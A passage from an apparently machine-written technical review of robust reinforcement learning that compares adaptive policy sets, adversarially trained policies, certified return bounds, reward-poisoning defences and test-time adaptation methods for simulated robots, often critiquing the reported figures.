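Belaire and colleagues also tested MAD and PGD, which Liu and colleagues had not used. They state that their methods beat PROTECTED, with or without adaptation, in every case except Ant, but their results contain another exception. On Walker2d under MAD, PROTECTED earns 5,148 after full adaptation and A3B earns 5,025. The difference is small, and PROTECTED's return varies much more, with a standard deviation of 1,416 against 94 for A3B.

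PROTECTED compares better with A3B after ten episodes than in the main comparison. Under PA-AD, it has a higher return on all four tasks. Under MAD, it has a higher return on HalfCheetah and Ant, while A3B's return is slightly higher on Hopper and much higher on Walker2d. So A3B looks better for an agent that has to work from the first episode, while PROTECTED looks better under the strongest attack when the agent can have ten trials first.

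Another experiment removed PROTECTED's memory by replacing the recurrent network with an ordinary one. These are the natural returns and the returns under MAD:

| Task | Without memory: no attack | Without memory: MAD | A3B: no attack | A3B: MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,451 | 2,198 | 3,766 | 3,370 |
| Walker2d | 3,509 | 3,410 | 5,341 | 5,025 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,210 | 2,241 | 5,538 | 4,986 |
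| Ant | 3,997 | 2,331 | 5,580 | 4,071 |

Belaire and colleagues conclude that PROTECTED depends heavily on memory, because memory helps the agent infer what the attacker is doing. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that memory helps policies trained against an attacker, but this experiment is weak evidence for the conclusion. Liu and colleagues used memory only on HalfCheetah and Ant, so removing it should have changed nothing on Hopper and Walker2d. Returns on those two tasks were nonetheless much lower, which suggests that the networks or their training differed in some other way.

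The figures for Ant may also be a mistake. Both returns, 3,997 and 2,331, and their standard deviations appear elsewhere in the paper as results for HalfCheetah without adaptation. For HalfCheetah, one table lists 3,997 under PGD and another lists it under MAD, but a different table gives 4,551 for MAD.

Doubling MAD's budget on HalfCheetah from 0.15 to 0.3 cut A3B's return by 22%, from 4,986 to 3,896, and PROTECTED's by 47%, from 4,551 to 2,410. On Hopper, A3B lost 14% and PROTECTED lost 22%. These results suggest that PROTECTED is more sensitive than A3B to attacks beyond the usual budget, although it is again unclear how much PROTECTED had adapted. The paper labels this version as adapted for ten episodes, but 4,551 is the paper's figure for PROTECTED without adaptation.

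### What a fair test would measure

A comparison of adaptive and fixed policies should count returns from the first episode, because the adapted agent's return alone doesn't show how long it takes to make up any early losses. Suppose PROTECTED earns 2,331 per episode on HalfCheetah during ten trial episodes and 4,411 afterwards, while WocaR-PPO earns 4,269 throughout. PROTECTED loses 1,938 relative to WocaR-PPO in each trial episode and gains 142 in each later one, so it needs about 137 more episodes to match WocaR-PPO's total return. If its return instead rose steadily from 2,331 to 4,411 over 800 episodes, it would need about 5,000 more. On Walker2d, PROTECTED would be ahead from the start.

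The number of trial episodes should appear beside every result, and competing methods should get the same number, because a designer who can run ten trials could also use them to choose among five WocaR-PPO policies. The trials should use the same attackers as the final measurement. At least one of those attackers should have been trained against the whole set of policies, with as much computing power as the attackers trained against single policies.

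Training also has to be repeated in full, because each policy in a training run builds on the one before, so five policies from one run are not five independent results. Liu and colleagues followed earlier work in reporting the median of 21 agents, but readers also need the spread across those agents to judge whether a lead of 142 would appear again if training were repeated.

### Budgets that fit the policy

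All these results depend on the attack budget, which sets the same maximum change for every number in an observation. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) show in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* how arbitrary such a uniform limit can be. They added a constant error of 0.4 to one reading at a time for a Hopper PPO policy that had a return of 3,548 without the error. The return was 3,584 when the error was in the torso's angle, but fell to 415 when it was in the speed at which the torso turns.

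Their method, PD-NUUS, gives each reading its own budget, which also changes with the robot's state. The designer chooses β, the largest acceptable loss of return, and the method looks for the largest budgets rᵢ(s) that respect it:

maximise the average of Σᵢ rᵢ(s) subject to J(π) − J(π, ν) ≤ β for every attacker ν within those budgets.

Here J is the discounted return, which gives later rewards less weight. Solving the problem exactly is impractical, so Chen and colleagues approximate how the policy's actions and their value respond to small errors. Budgets are small for readings that strongly affect the outcome and large for the others. A penalty on large changes in behaviour helps keep the approximation valid, since an attacked robot may reach states it would not normally visit.

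The experiments covered four kinds of trained policy on HalfCheetah, each under four attacks. The table shows the largest loss of discounted return. Without an attack, the policies had returns between 331 and 422.

| Perturbation limit | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same budget for all readings, ε = 0.1 | 253.5 | 1.4 | 102.0 | 8.8 |
| PD-NUUS, β = 20 | 17.2 | 4.2 | 13.4 | 19.9 |

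An attack with the same ε barely affects one policy but removes most of another's return. Losses under PD-NUUS are much closer to the level the designer chose, β. Across all three tasks, the loss stayed within β in 77% of 48 tests. In some of the other tests it was far above β. For example, SA-PPO lost 128 on Walker2d with β = 40.

Discounted return can also understate serious failures. A reward 200 steps into an episode has only 13% of the weight of an immediate one, so a late fall reduces discounted return only slightly. On Hopper with β = 40, SA-PPO lost at most 31 in discounted return, but the PA-AD attack reduced its undiscounted return from 3,203 to 1,198.

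PD-NUUS shows where a policy is vulnerable, but its returns can't be used to rank defences against a common attacker because it gives a robust policy larger attack budgets than a fragile one. Chen and colleagues tested only single policies. The policies in a set would be sensitive to different readings, so budgets fitted to one could be far too large or too small for the others. A version of PD-NUUS for sets would have to limit the loss of the best policy available.

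### Guarantees instead of tests

Researchers may train many attackers and still miss a stronger one. A certificate avoids this problem by setting a lower bound on the agent's return under any attack within the budget. Li and colleagues (not the group behind BARPO) calculate such bounds for a policy that adds random noise to its own observations. Their attack budget covers a whole episode.

The noise makes the attacker's changes harder to distinguish from chance. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker can change the readings by a total of ε. The attack can then shift the probability of any event by at most

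2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If ε equals σ, this is about 0.38. An agent that succeeds in 90% of episodes without an attack would then still succeed in at least 52% with one. For general returns, the method finds the least favourable distribution of episodes that the limit allows. It estimates this from simulated episodes, with a safety margin for sampling error. The derivation assumes that the attacker spends the whole budget on the first observation, an assumption that it takes from earlier certification work.

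Li and colleagues extend these bounds to a risk-averse objective, roughly the average return minus a multiple of its variance. On Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-replacement problem, training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bound, especially for larger budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered it again because the policies became overcautious.

These guarantees still cover much smaller changes than the attacks on walking robots make. Li and colleagues consider total budgets below 1, measured as the Euclidean length of the whole sequence of changes. An attacker that shifts all 11 of Hopper's readings by 0.075 for 1,000 steps makes a total change of about 7.9. With the noise level they use on Lunar Lander, 0.05, the method could guarantee nothing against a budget of that size.

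Their method also covers only a single policy. Certifying each policy separately and keeping the highest bound would understate what the set can achieve. In the earlier four-policy example, separate certificates for A and B could guarantee at most 4, although one of the two earns at least 5.64 under any fixed mixture of attack and no attack. A certificate for the set would have to account for the policies together and subtract the return that the selector loses while finding the right one.

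## Known failures and proposed remedies

Searching for the right policy does little harm in a simulator, where a robot that falls can be reset for the next episode, but a real car that crashes during the search can't be reset. The selector also needs an accurate measure of return, the attacker may respond to the selector's choices, and the set may contain no policy that can cope.

### When one bad episode is too many

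PROTECTED's selector adapts only between episodes. Belaire and colleagues argue that this is too late for a self-driving car but do not test this. Suppose one of five policies crashes under the current attack and earns 0, while the other four earn the maximum return of 1. With EXP3 and the learning rate of 0.02 that suits 800 episodes, the agent crashes about 11 times before it practically stops using that policy. A learning rate of 0.1 would reduce this to about two crashes but make the selector more sensitive to chance results. At any learning rate, the first episode has a one-in-five chance of ending in a crash.

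The agent could respond sooner if it had some sign of trouble before the episode ended. In 2018, Havens and colleagues proposed a supervising agent that detects an attack and switches to another sub-policy. Belaire and colleagues instead train a single policy to account for possible attacks at every step.

They start from the difference between a policy's expected return without an attack, V, and with one, U, which they call the adversarial counterfactual error. Nobody can compute U without knowing the attacker's rule, so they approximate the difference with a sum over steps. If the agent sees ŝ and takes action a, that step contributes

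R(ŝ, a) − Σₛ b(s) R(s, a).

This is the reward the agent would earn if the observation were true, minus the average reward, weighted by the belief b, over the states that could have produced that observation. Training sums these differences over future steps, multiplies the total by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from PPO's usual estimate of how good an action is. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations in which a false observation could hide a state with lower reward.

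Belaire and colleagues prove that this sum is close to V − U if the attack barely changes the probabilities of the next observation. But the guarantee is weak. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no return can exceed 100, but the error bound can be as large as 9,900 times the change in those probabilities, so it is informative only if that change is below about 1%.

The belief can take two forms. A2B considers the states within ε of the observation and gives more weight to those where the policy would act very differently, because an attacker gains most from hiding them. A3B also considers whether the attacker had a better option. It gives each state s the score

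z(s) = (change in action from showing ŝ) / (change in action from the most disruptive permitted observation),

and a weight proportional to e^z(s). Both changes are relative to what the policy would do if it saw s.

Suppose the true state is either s₁ or s₂, and an attacker shows the agent ŝ. This changes the action by 0.9 if the true state is s₁ and by 1.0 if it is s₂. The most disruptive observation would change it by 1.0 from s₁ and by 5.0 from s₂. A2B gives s₂ a weight of 52%. A3B divides each change by the largest one possible from that state, which gives scores of 0.9 for s₁ and 0.2 for s₂. It therefore gives s₁ a weight of 67%, because an attacker in s₂ would probably have shown something else. (The example ignores that the measure of change, the KL divergence, depends on the order in which two policies are compared.) Since the scores lie between 0 and about 1, no state gets more than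 about 2.7 times the weight of another, and A3B never rules a candidate out.

These beliefs are used only in training. In the main version, the trained policy receives only the current observation, so it does not infer during an episode whether it is under attack, but it has the advantage of being cautious from the first step. When Belaire and colleagues compared gaits, PPO's policy ran fast on the back leg alone, WocaR-PPO's moved more steadily, and A3B's used both legs while keeping a wide range of motion.

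A3B was also tested on two simulated driving tasks, highway driving and merging into traffic. The score rewards distance covered without a serious collision.

| Policy | Highway: no attack | Highway: MAD | Highway: PGD | Merging: no attack | Merging: MAD | Merging: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.8 | 13.6 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| WocaR-PPO | 21.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 14.9 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
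| A3B | 23.8 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

A3B loses almost nothing on average, but its highway score under PGD has a standard deviation of 14.1. Some runs were therefore probably far worse than the average, and those runs matter most for a car. The comparison does not include PROTECTED, so it doesn't show how a policy set would drive. A designer could also combine the two approaches by training every policy in a set with A3B, which should make the first few policies drawn less dangerous.

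#### Identifying what can be identified

A policy can also learn about its surroundings while it acts and stay cautious about what it still doesn't know. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs, and the farther one takes any size. The robot knows neither the size of its peg nor how strongly its arm responds to commands. It can learn the arm's response from a few movements, but it can learn the peg's size only by trying to insert it. The robust plan is to correct for the arm's response and go to the farther box.

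SIRSA keeps a range of possible values for each unknown property. Several neural networks, trained in environments whose properties are known, estimate these values from the robot's recent experience. The average of the estimates becomes the centre of a new range, and how much they differ determines its width. The range is an extra input to the policy. SIRSA updates it at every step, so in effect it does a selector's job continuously instead of once per episode.

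Training maximises the policy's conditional value at risk, which is its average return over the worst fraction α of the values in the range. With 20 sampled values and α = 0.1, for example, it maximises the average of the two lowest estimated returns. An α of 1 gives the ordinary average, and an α close to 0 gives the worst case.

Xie and colleagues report better worst-case performance in new environments than with identification or robust training alone, but disagreement between the networks may be a poor measure of uncertainty. Each network learns to minimise its squared error, so if the robot's experience reveals nothing about the peg's size, the best estimate is the middle of the range of possible sizes. With enough training, all the networks could predict a medium-sized peg, and the range of their estimates would shrink even though the size is still unknown. SIRSA addresses changed dynamics,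 but it doesn't protect against attacks on the observations because it assumes they are correct.

#### Recovering without a reset

Some failures leave a robot damaged but able to move. In the field, nobody returns it to its starting position between trials, so each trial begins where the last one ended. Kim (2026) studied this case in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, using a simulated six-legged robot. While the robot is walking, one leg comes off, breaks at the lower segment, or locks at its joints.

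The robot can choose among 24 gaits. Before deployment, Kim's method, PGRR, runs candidate gaits for 12 seconds each under many kinds of damage and fits models that predict how well a gait will hold up. After the damage, it repeats these steps:

1. Choose an untried gait using pessimistic predictions, meaning the predicted value minus a multiple of its uncertainty.
2. Run the gait for 0.75 seconds, and for another 0.75 seconds if it seems to work.
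3. Use the result to correct the predictions for similar gaits.
4. Walk for 0.75 seconds with the best gait found so far.

The search lasts at most ten trials, and the robot then walks with the chosen gait for three seconds. Kim scores this final walk from 0 to 1 on speed, straightness, energy use and stability compared with the undamaged robot.

Over 108 test tasks, PGRR's final score was 0.106 higher than that of a search modelled on Cully and colleagues' method, and the share of tasks that ended with almost no useful movement was 27.8 percentage points lower. Compared with keeping the normal gait, PGRR's final score was 0.086 higher and that share was 17.6 percentage points lower.

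The benefit is much less certain when the trials also count. Kim's recovery score averages the quality of the trials and the final walk, and PGRR scored only 0.009 higher than no adaptation (95% interval −0.017 to 0.035). With locked joints, it scored 0.035 lower, though this difference could also be due to chance. The normal gait still worked fairly well in that case, so experimenting could lower the score more.

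After the loss of a whole leg or its lower segment, PGRR stopped after one trial in 25 of 36 tasks for each type of damage. Its stopping rules allow this only if the walking score falls below 0.35, so these were not quick successes. The recovery score in these tasks rose only from about 0.10 to 0.13. Although PGRR often finds a better gait than the alternatives do, that gait is not necessarily good. The evidence so far comes from one simulated robot.

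### When the reward is missing or false

A simulator can give the selector each episode's true return, but a real robot may have to calculate the return from its own sensors. An attack on Walker2d's velocity readings, for example, could then also falsify the return.

Suppose policy A earns 0.8 on average and policy B earns 0.5. Whenever A runs, the attacker changes the reported return to 0.4. The selector learns to choose B in almost every episode, so the attacker rarely has to act, but the agent earns an average of 0.3 less in each of those episodes than it would with A.

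Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, proved how much damage such an attacker can do. The attacker's budget C is the total amount by which it changes the reported returns, which lie between 0 and 1. It acts after seeing which policy ran and what it earned. Earlier work mostly assumed that the attacker alters the returns before the selector chooses, in which case choosing at random protects the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that randomisation, including that used by EXP3.P, a relative of EXP3, is less effective if the attacker sees the choice first.

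Another result, adapted from earlier work, suggests that efficient selectors are fragile. If a selector has total regret R when nobody interferes, an attacker with a budget proportional to R can make it lose a constant amount per episode. For example, if the regret grows like √T, a budget that grows like √T is enough. A selector that learns quickly tries poor policies only a few times, so an attacker needs to falsify only a few results to make the best policy look poor.

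If the designer knows a limit on C, the selector can allow for it. Wang and colleagues' algorithm runs the remaining policies in turn and gives each average return a margin of error of

√(log(2/δ)/n) + C/n,

where n is the number of times the policy has run and δ is the accepted probability of error. The first term covers chance, and the second covers the possibility that the attacker spent its whole budget on this policy. The algorithm drops a policy once its average is too far below the best one for the margins to explain.

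If a policy's true average is Δ below the best, the second term delays its removal by roughly C/Δ episodes. Each of these episodes loses Δ, so the attack causes a total loss of about C per policy, or KC for K policies. Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of this order. A larger set is therefore easier to exploit and slower to search.

If the designer has no limit on C, the guarantee is weaker. The regret of one algorithm is at most about

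√(KT) + KC²,

ignoring constants and logarithms. For five policies, 10,000 episodes and C = 10, this is about 720. If C reaches 45, it exceeds 10,000, which is more than the agent could possibly lose. An attacker that falsifies the equivalent of 45 full returns out of 10,000 can therefore make the guarantee worthless. Wang and colleagues' experiments also favour their algorithms over earlier ones in most cases, especially with large budgets. But all these results assume that each policy's true average return stays the same, so they do not cover an attacker that falsifies returns and also changes its attack on the observations.

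#### Learning to distrust rewards

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?*, trained a learner to cope with false rewards instead of deriving a rule for doing so. The learner is a transformer that chooses each action from a record of past states, actions and rewards. Its parameters stay fixed at deployment, so it learns only from the growing record.

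The attacker replaces the reward with a false one in a fraction of the steps. In the simplest version, it adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to each action's reward. The transformer first learns to predict the best action in tasks with true rewards. One attacker per task then learns to lower the true return, with a penalty for exceeding its budget, while the transformer learns to predict the best action from the falsified record.

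Such learning is possible because false rewards can leave a pattern. If an action earns about 0.8 and the attacker subtracts 1 from 40% of its rewards, the average falls to 0.4, below that of an action that earns 0.5. But 60% of the rewards still cluster around 0.8, and a learner that has encountered such attacks before can give the low values less weight.

Sasnauskas and colleagues report that their method clearly outperforms standard and robust bandit algorithms against a learned attacker. They found similar results against an attacker that adapts to the learner's past choices and in tasks with several states. These experimental results do not guarantee robustness to other attacks. Training also requires the best action for every practice task, so a designer building a selector this way would need many simulated deployments in which the best policy is known.

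#### Adapting without any reward

If the robot can't measure its reward, it needs another signal. One candidate is the critic, which estimates future return. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, keep the critic after training and use it to adjust the policy while the robot walks. Their simplest method, QMAX, stores recent observations o and changes the policy π to increase the average of

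Q(o, π(o)),

where Q is the critic's estimate of the return that follows from an action. The critic itself stays fixed. They also mention a method from 2023 that uses value estimates to choose among trained behaviours during a single deployment, which is closer to a policy set.

The other candidate is prediction error. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot lifting an uneven bar. If the bar tilts, the robot can learn from a low reward only that its grip was bad, but it can infer where the bar's centre of mass is from the direction and size of the tilt.

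Their system, SCOUT, stores its assumptions about the object in a list of numbers, q. One network predicts the result of an action from q, and the policy uses the same q to choose the next action. After each attempt, SCOUT changes q to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual results:

q ← q − α · (gradient of the squared prediction error with respect to q),

where α is the step size. Every other parameter stays fixed. In training, the networks learn to predict well and to make each correction of q lead to a better next action. The policy cannot forget its skills at deployment because only q changes.

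On five simulated tasks, including pushing an uneven bar and opening a box, SCOUT needed the fewest attempts of any method tested. An earlier method, ISE, needed about 1.6 times as many by the researchers' aggregate score. SCOUT still needs repeated attempts, so it reduces the number of failures without eliminating them.

Both signals depend on the robot's observations, so an attacker who changes them can distort the critic's estimates or the prediction errors and influence how the robot adapts. The experiments on these methods vary physical conditions such as friction, loads and hidden weight distributions, so they are not evidence that the methods are safe against attacks.

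### When the attacker learns too

EXP3's regret bound holds even if the attacker studies all past episodes before choosing its next attack. But regret compares policies on the attacks that occurred, even if the attacker would have responded differently to another policy.

The following invented example has two policies. The numbers are returns per episode.

| Policy | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
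| Fast | 8 | 3 |
| Quiet | 6 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker notices the robot only when it uses the fast policy, and attacks only in the episode after that. The fast policy earns 2 more than the quiet one whether or not the robot is under attack, so an agent that always uses it has zero regret. But that agent earns only 3 per episode because it is always under attack. An agent that always uses the quiet policy earns 6 per episode, with a regret of 2. EXP3 would learn to use the fast policy and earn half of what it could have earned with the quiet one.

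The example proves that low regret does not ensure a good return against an attacker that responds to the agent. It does not show how often real attackers behave this way, and Liu and colleagues' guarantee is still of some use when they do. In the earlier four-policy example, at least one of policies A and B would have averaged 5.64 or more whatever share of the episodes the attacker chose to attack, so an agent with both would average at least 5.64 minus its average regret.

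This minimum falls to 4 if the attacker can recognise the policy during an episode, perhaps from the robot's gait. It could then attack only when the agent uses A, so A would earn 2 under attack and B would earn 4 without an attack. Adding policy C, which earns 6 in both conditions, would raise the minimum from 4 to 6. Against attackers that cannot recognise policies, C raises it only from 5.64 to 6. A policy trained for the worst case can therefore be more valuable in a set than its small effect on the optimality gap suggests.

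The on-off attackers in Liu and colleagues' tests did not respond to the selector. Experiments with other kinds of learners suggest that attackers that do respond could cause serious harm. In *Learning to Attack*, Telikani and Gandomi (2026) built an attacker that learns from a bandit algorithm's choices while the algorithm is itself learning, and they report that it causes more regret than earlier attacks.

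A direct test would treat the policy set and its selector as one agent and train an attacker over whole series of episodes, with the agent's total loss as the attacker's reward. The attacker could then learn, for example, to stay inactive until the selector has settled on a fragile policy. Training it would take a lot of compute, because a single attempt could last hundreds of episodes.

### When no policy in the set can cope

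If every policy in the set fails after a change, a better selector cannot restore the lost performance. This follows from the definition of the optimality gap, and SMERL's failures under the largest changes are consistent with it. Adding more policies in advance is not always practical, since some tasks require as many as 2ᴴ. The agent then has to change an existing policy or create a new one.

#### Changing the policy while it runs

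QMAX can fail under a severe shift because its critic was never trained on the new conditions. The critic may greatly overestimate the value of some action, and the policy then moves towards that action. Alfarra and colleagues found that this can make the robot's movements brittle. Their full method, TEMPO, is designed to make QMAX more stable.

TEMPO changes QMAX in two ways. Its critic predicts a probability distribution over returns, and TEMPO rewards the policy for choosing actions where this distribution is spread out as well as high on average:

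maximise the average of Q(o, π(o)) + λH(o, π(o)).

H is the entropy of the predicted distribution, a measure of its spread, and λ is 0.5. This discourages the policy from exploiting a few overconfident estimates from the critic. TEMPO also keeps the observations with the lowest predicted returns and trains on them more often, to focus on situations where the robot performs poorly.

PGRR penalizes uncertainty to avoid gaits whose results are hard to predict, while TEMPO does the opposite. Both choices helped in their own tests. Removing PGRR's penalty lowered the final walking score by 0.068, and adding the entropy term raised QMAX's return by 0.5 to 1.6. This may be because PGRR commits the robot to a whole gait, which may make it fall, whereas TEMPO makes only very small changes to a gait that already works to some extent.

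In simulation, Alfarra and colleagues attached a weight to a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, and put it on slippery or rocky ground. Across eight combinations of these conditions, the average return was 11.2 without adaptation, about 12.4 with QMAX and 14.1 with TEMPO. The return improved most, from 7.8 to 14.6, with a weight on the torso and very rocky ground. With the same weight on a slippery floor, it rose only from 4.2 to 5.6, so adaptation did not always restore good walking. The original policy had trained only on flat ground without any variation, and one with broader training might have gained less from adaptation.

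They also tested a real Go2 with weights on two of its legs. After four minutes of adaptation on the robot's own computer, its average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of a possible 150. The score rose for all five commands, each tested in five three-second trials.

Adaptation could also damage the policy's original skills. In simulation, Alfarra and colleagues made conditions gradually harder and then returned the robot to flat ground. Both QMAX and TEMPO immediately matched the original policy there, so the test showed no forgetting. This may be because the policy changed little, since TEMPO makes one small update every 128 steps, which would be only about 94 updates in four minutes on the real robot. Larger or longer adaptation may carry more risk.

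#### Adding new specialists

An agent can avoid overwriting old policies by storing them before it learns new ones. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (Vicco Zarate and Vicco, 2026) describes ENA, a system that does this with small networks improved by random mutation and selection. ENA searches harder when its current policy is failing. It keeps frozen copies of successful policies and groups them by the physical conditions in which they worked.

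ENA has to detect changes in conditions by itself. For CartPole, it learns a simple model of the dynamics for each known condition and checks which model best predicts what happens. This method gave too many false alarms on HalfCheetah, so there ENA resets the robot after every episode, plays a fixed sequence of 64 actions and compares the response with earlier ones.

The researchers trained ENA and two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, in three environments in sequence. They then froze the networks and tested whether each agent could still handle the earlier environments. The table shows each agent's return in the second environment at the end of training there and again after training in the third.

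| Agent | CartPole: before | CartPole: after | HalfCheetah: before | HalfCheetah: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 498 | 22 | 4,793 | 1,302 |
| SAC | 493 | 52 | 7,544 | 1,301 |
| ENA | 468 | 461 | 2,133 | 2,417 |

On HalfCheetah, PPO and SAC forgot most of what they had learned and ENA did not, but ENA had learned much less to begin with. In the first environment, SAC lost half its return and still earned 4,353, compared with ENA's 2,000. In the third, SAC earned 10,146 and ENA 1,773. Preventing forgetting is therefore not enough if the stored policies are mediocre.

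The choice of selector mattered as much as the archive, which can be useless if the selector doesn't account for how well its policies perform. ENA's selector estimates the current condition from both the dynamics and the returns, and switches policies if one does badly. With this selector, the agent succeeded in 83.2% of CartPole test episodes, compared with 59.2% when the selector relied on the detected condition alone. An agent with no archive, which used a random policy from its final population, succeeded in 63.3%.

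ENA trains while conditions change, but it adds specialists only during this training, and its policies stay fixed in the final tests. It also has to try many candidates in copies of the current environment, and on CartPole these trials took 85% of its training steps. That is feasible in a simulator, but a damaged robot cannot try hundreds of mutated gaits without risking more damage.

A designer could combine the two approaches by freezing the original set, adapting a copy of its best policy with a method such as TEMPO, and adding that copy to the set. If the copy proved unstable, the selector could return to the original policies, provided the failed trial did no lasting harm. The selector would also need time to evaluate the extra policy. Going from five policies to six raises EXP3's regret bound by about 16%, so the addition is worthwhile only if it increases return enough to make up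 for the extra evaluation.
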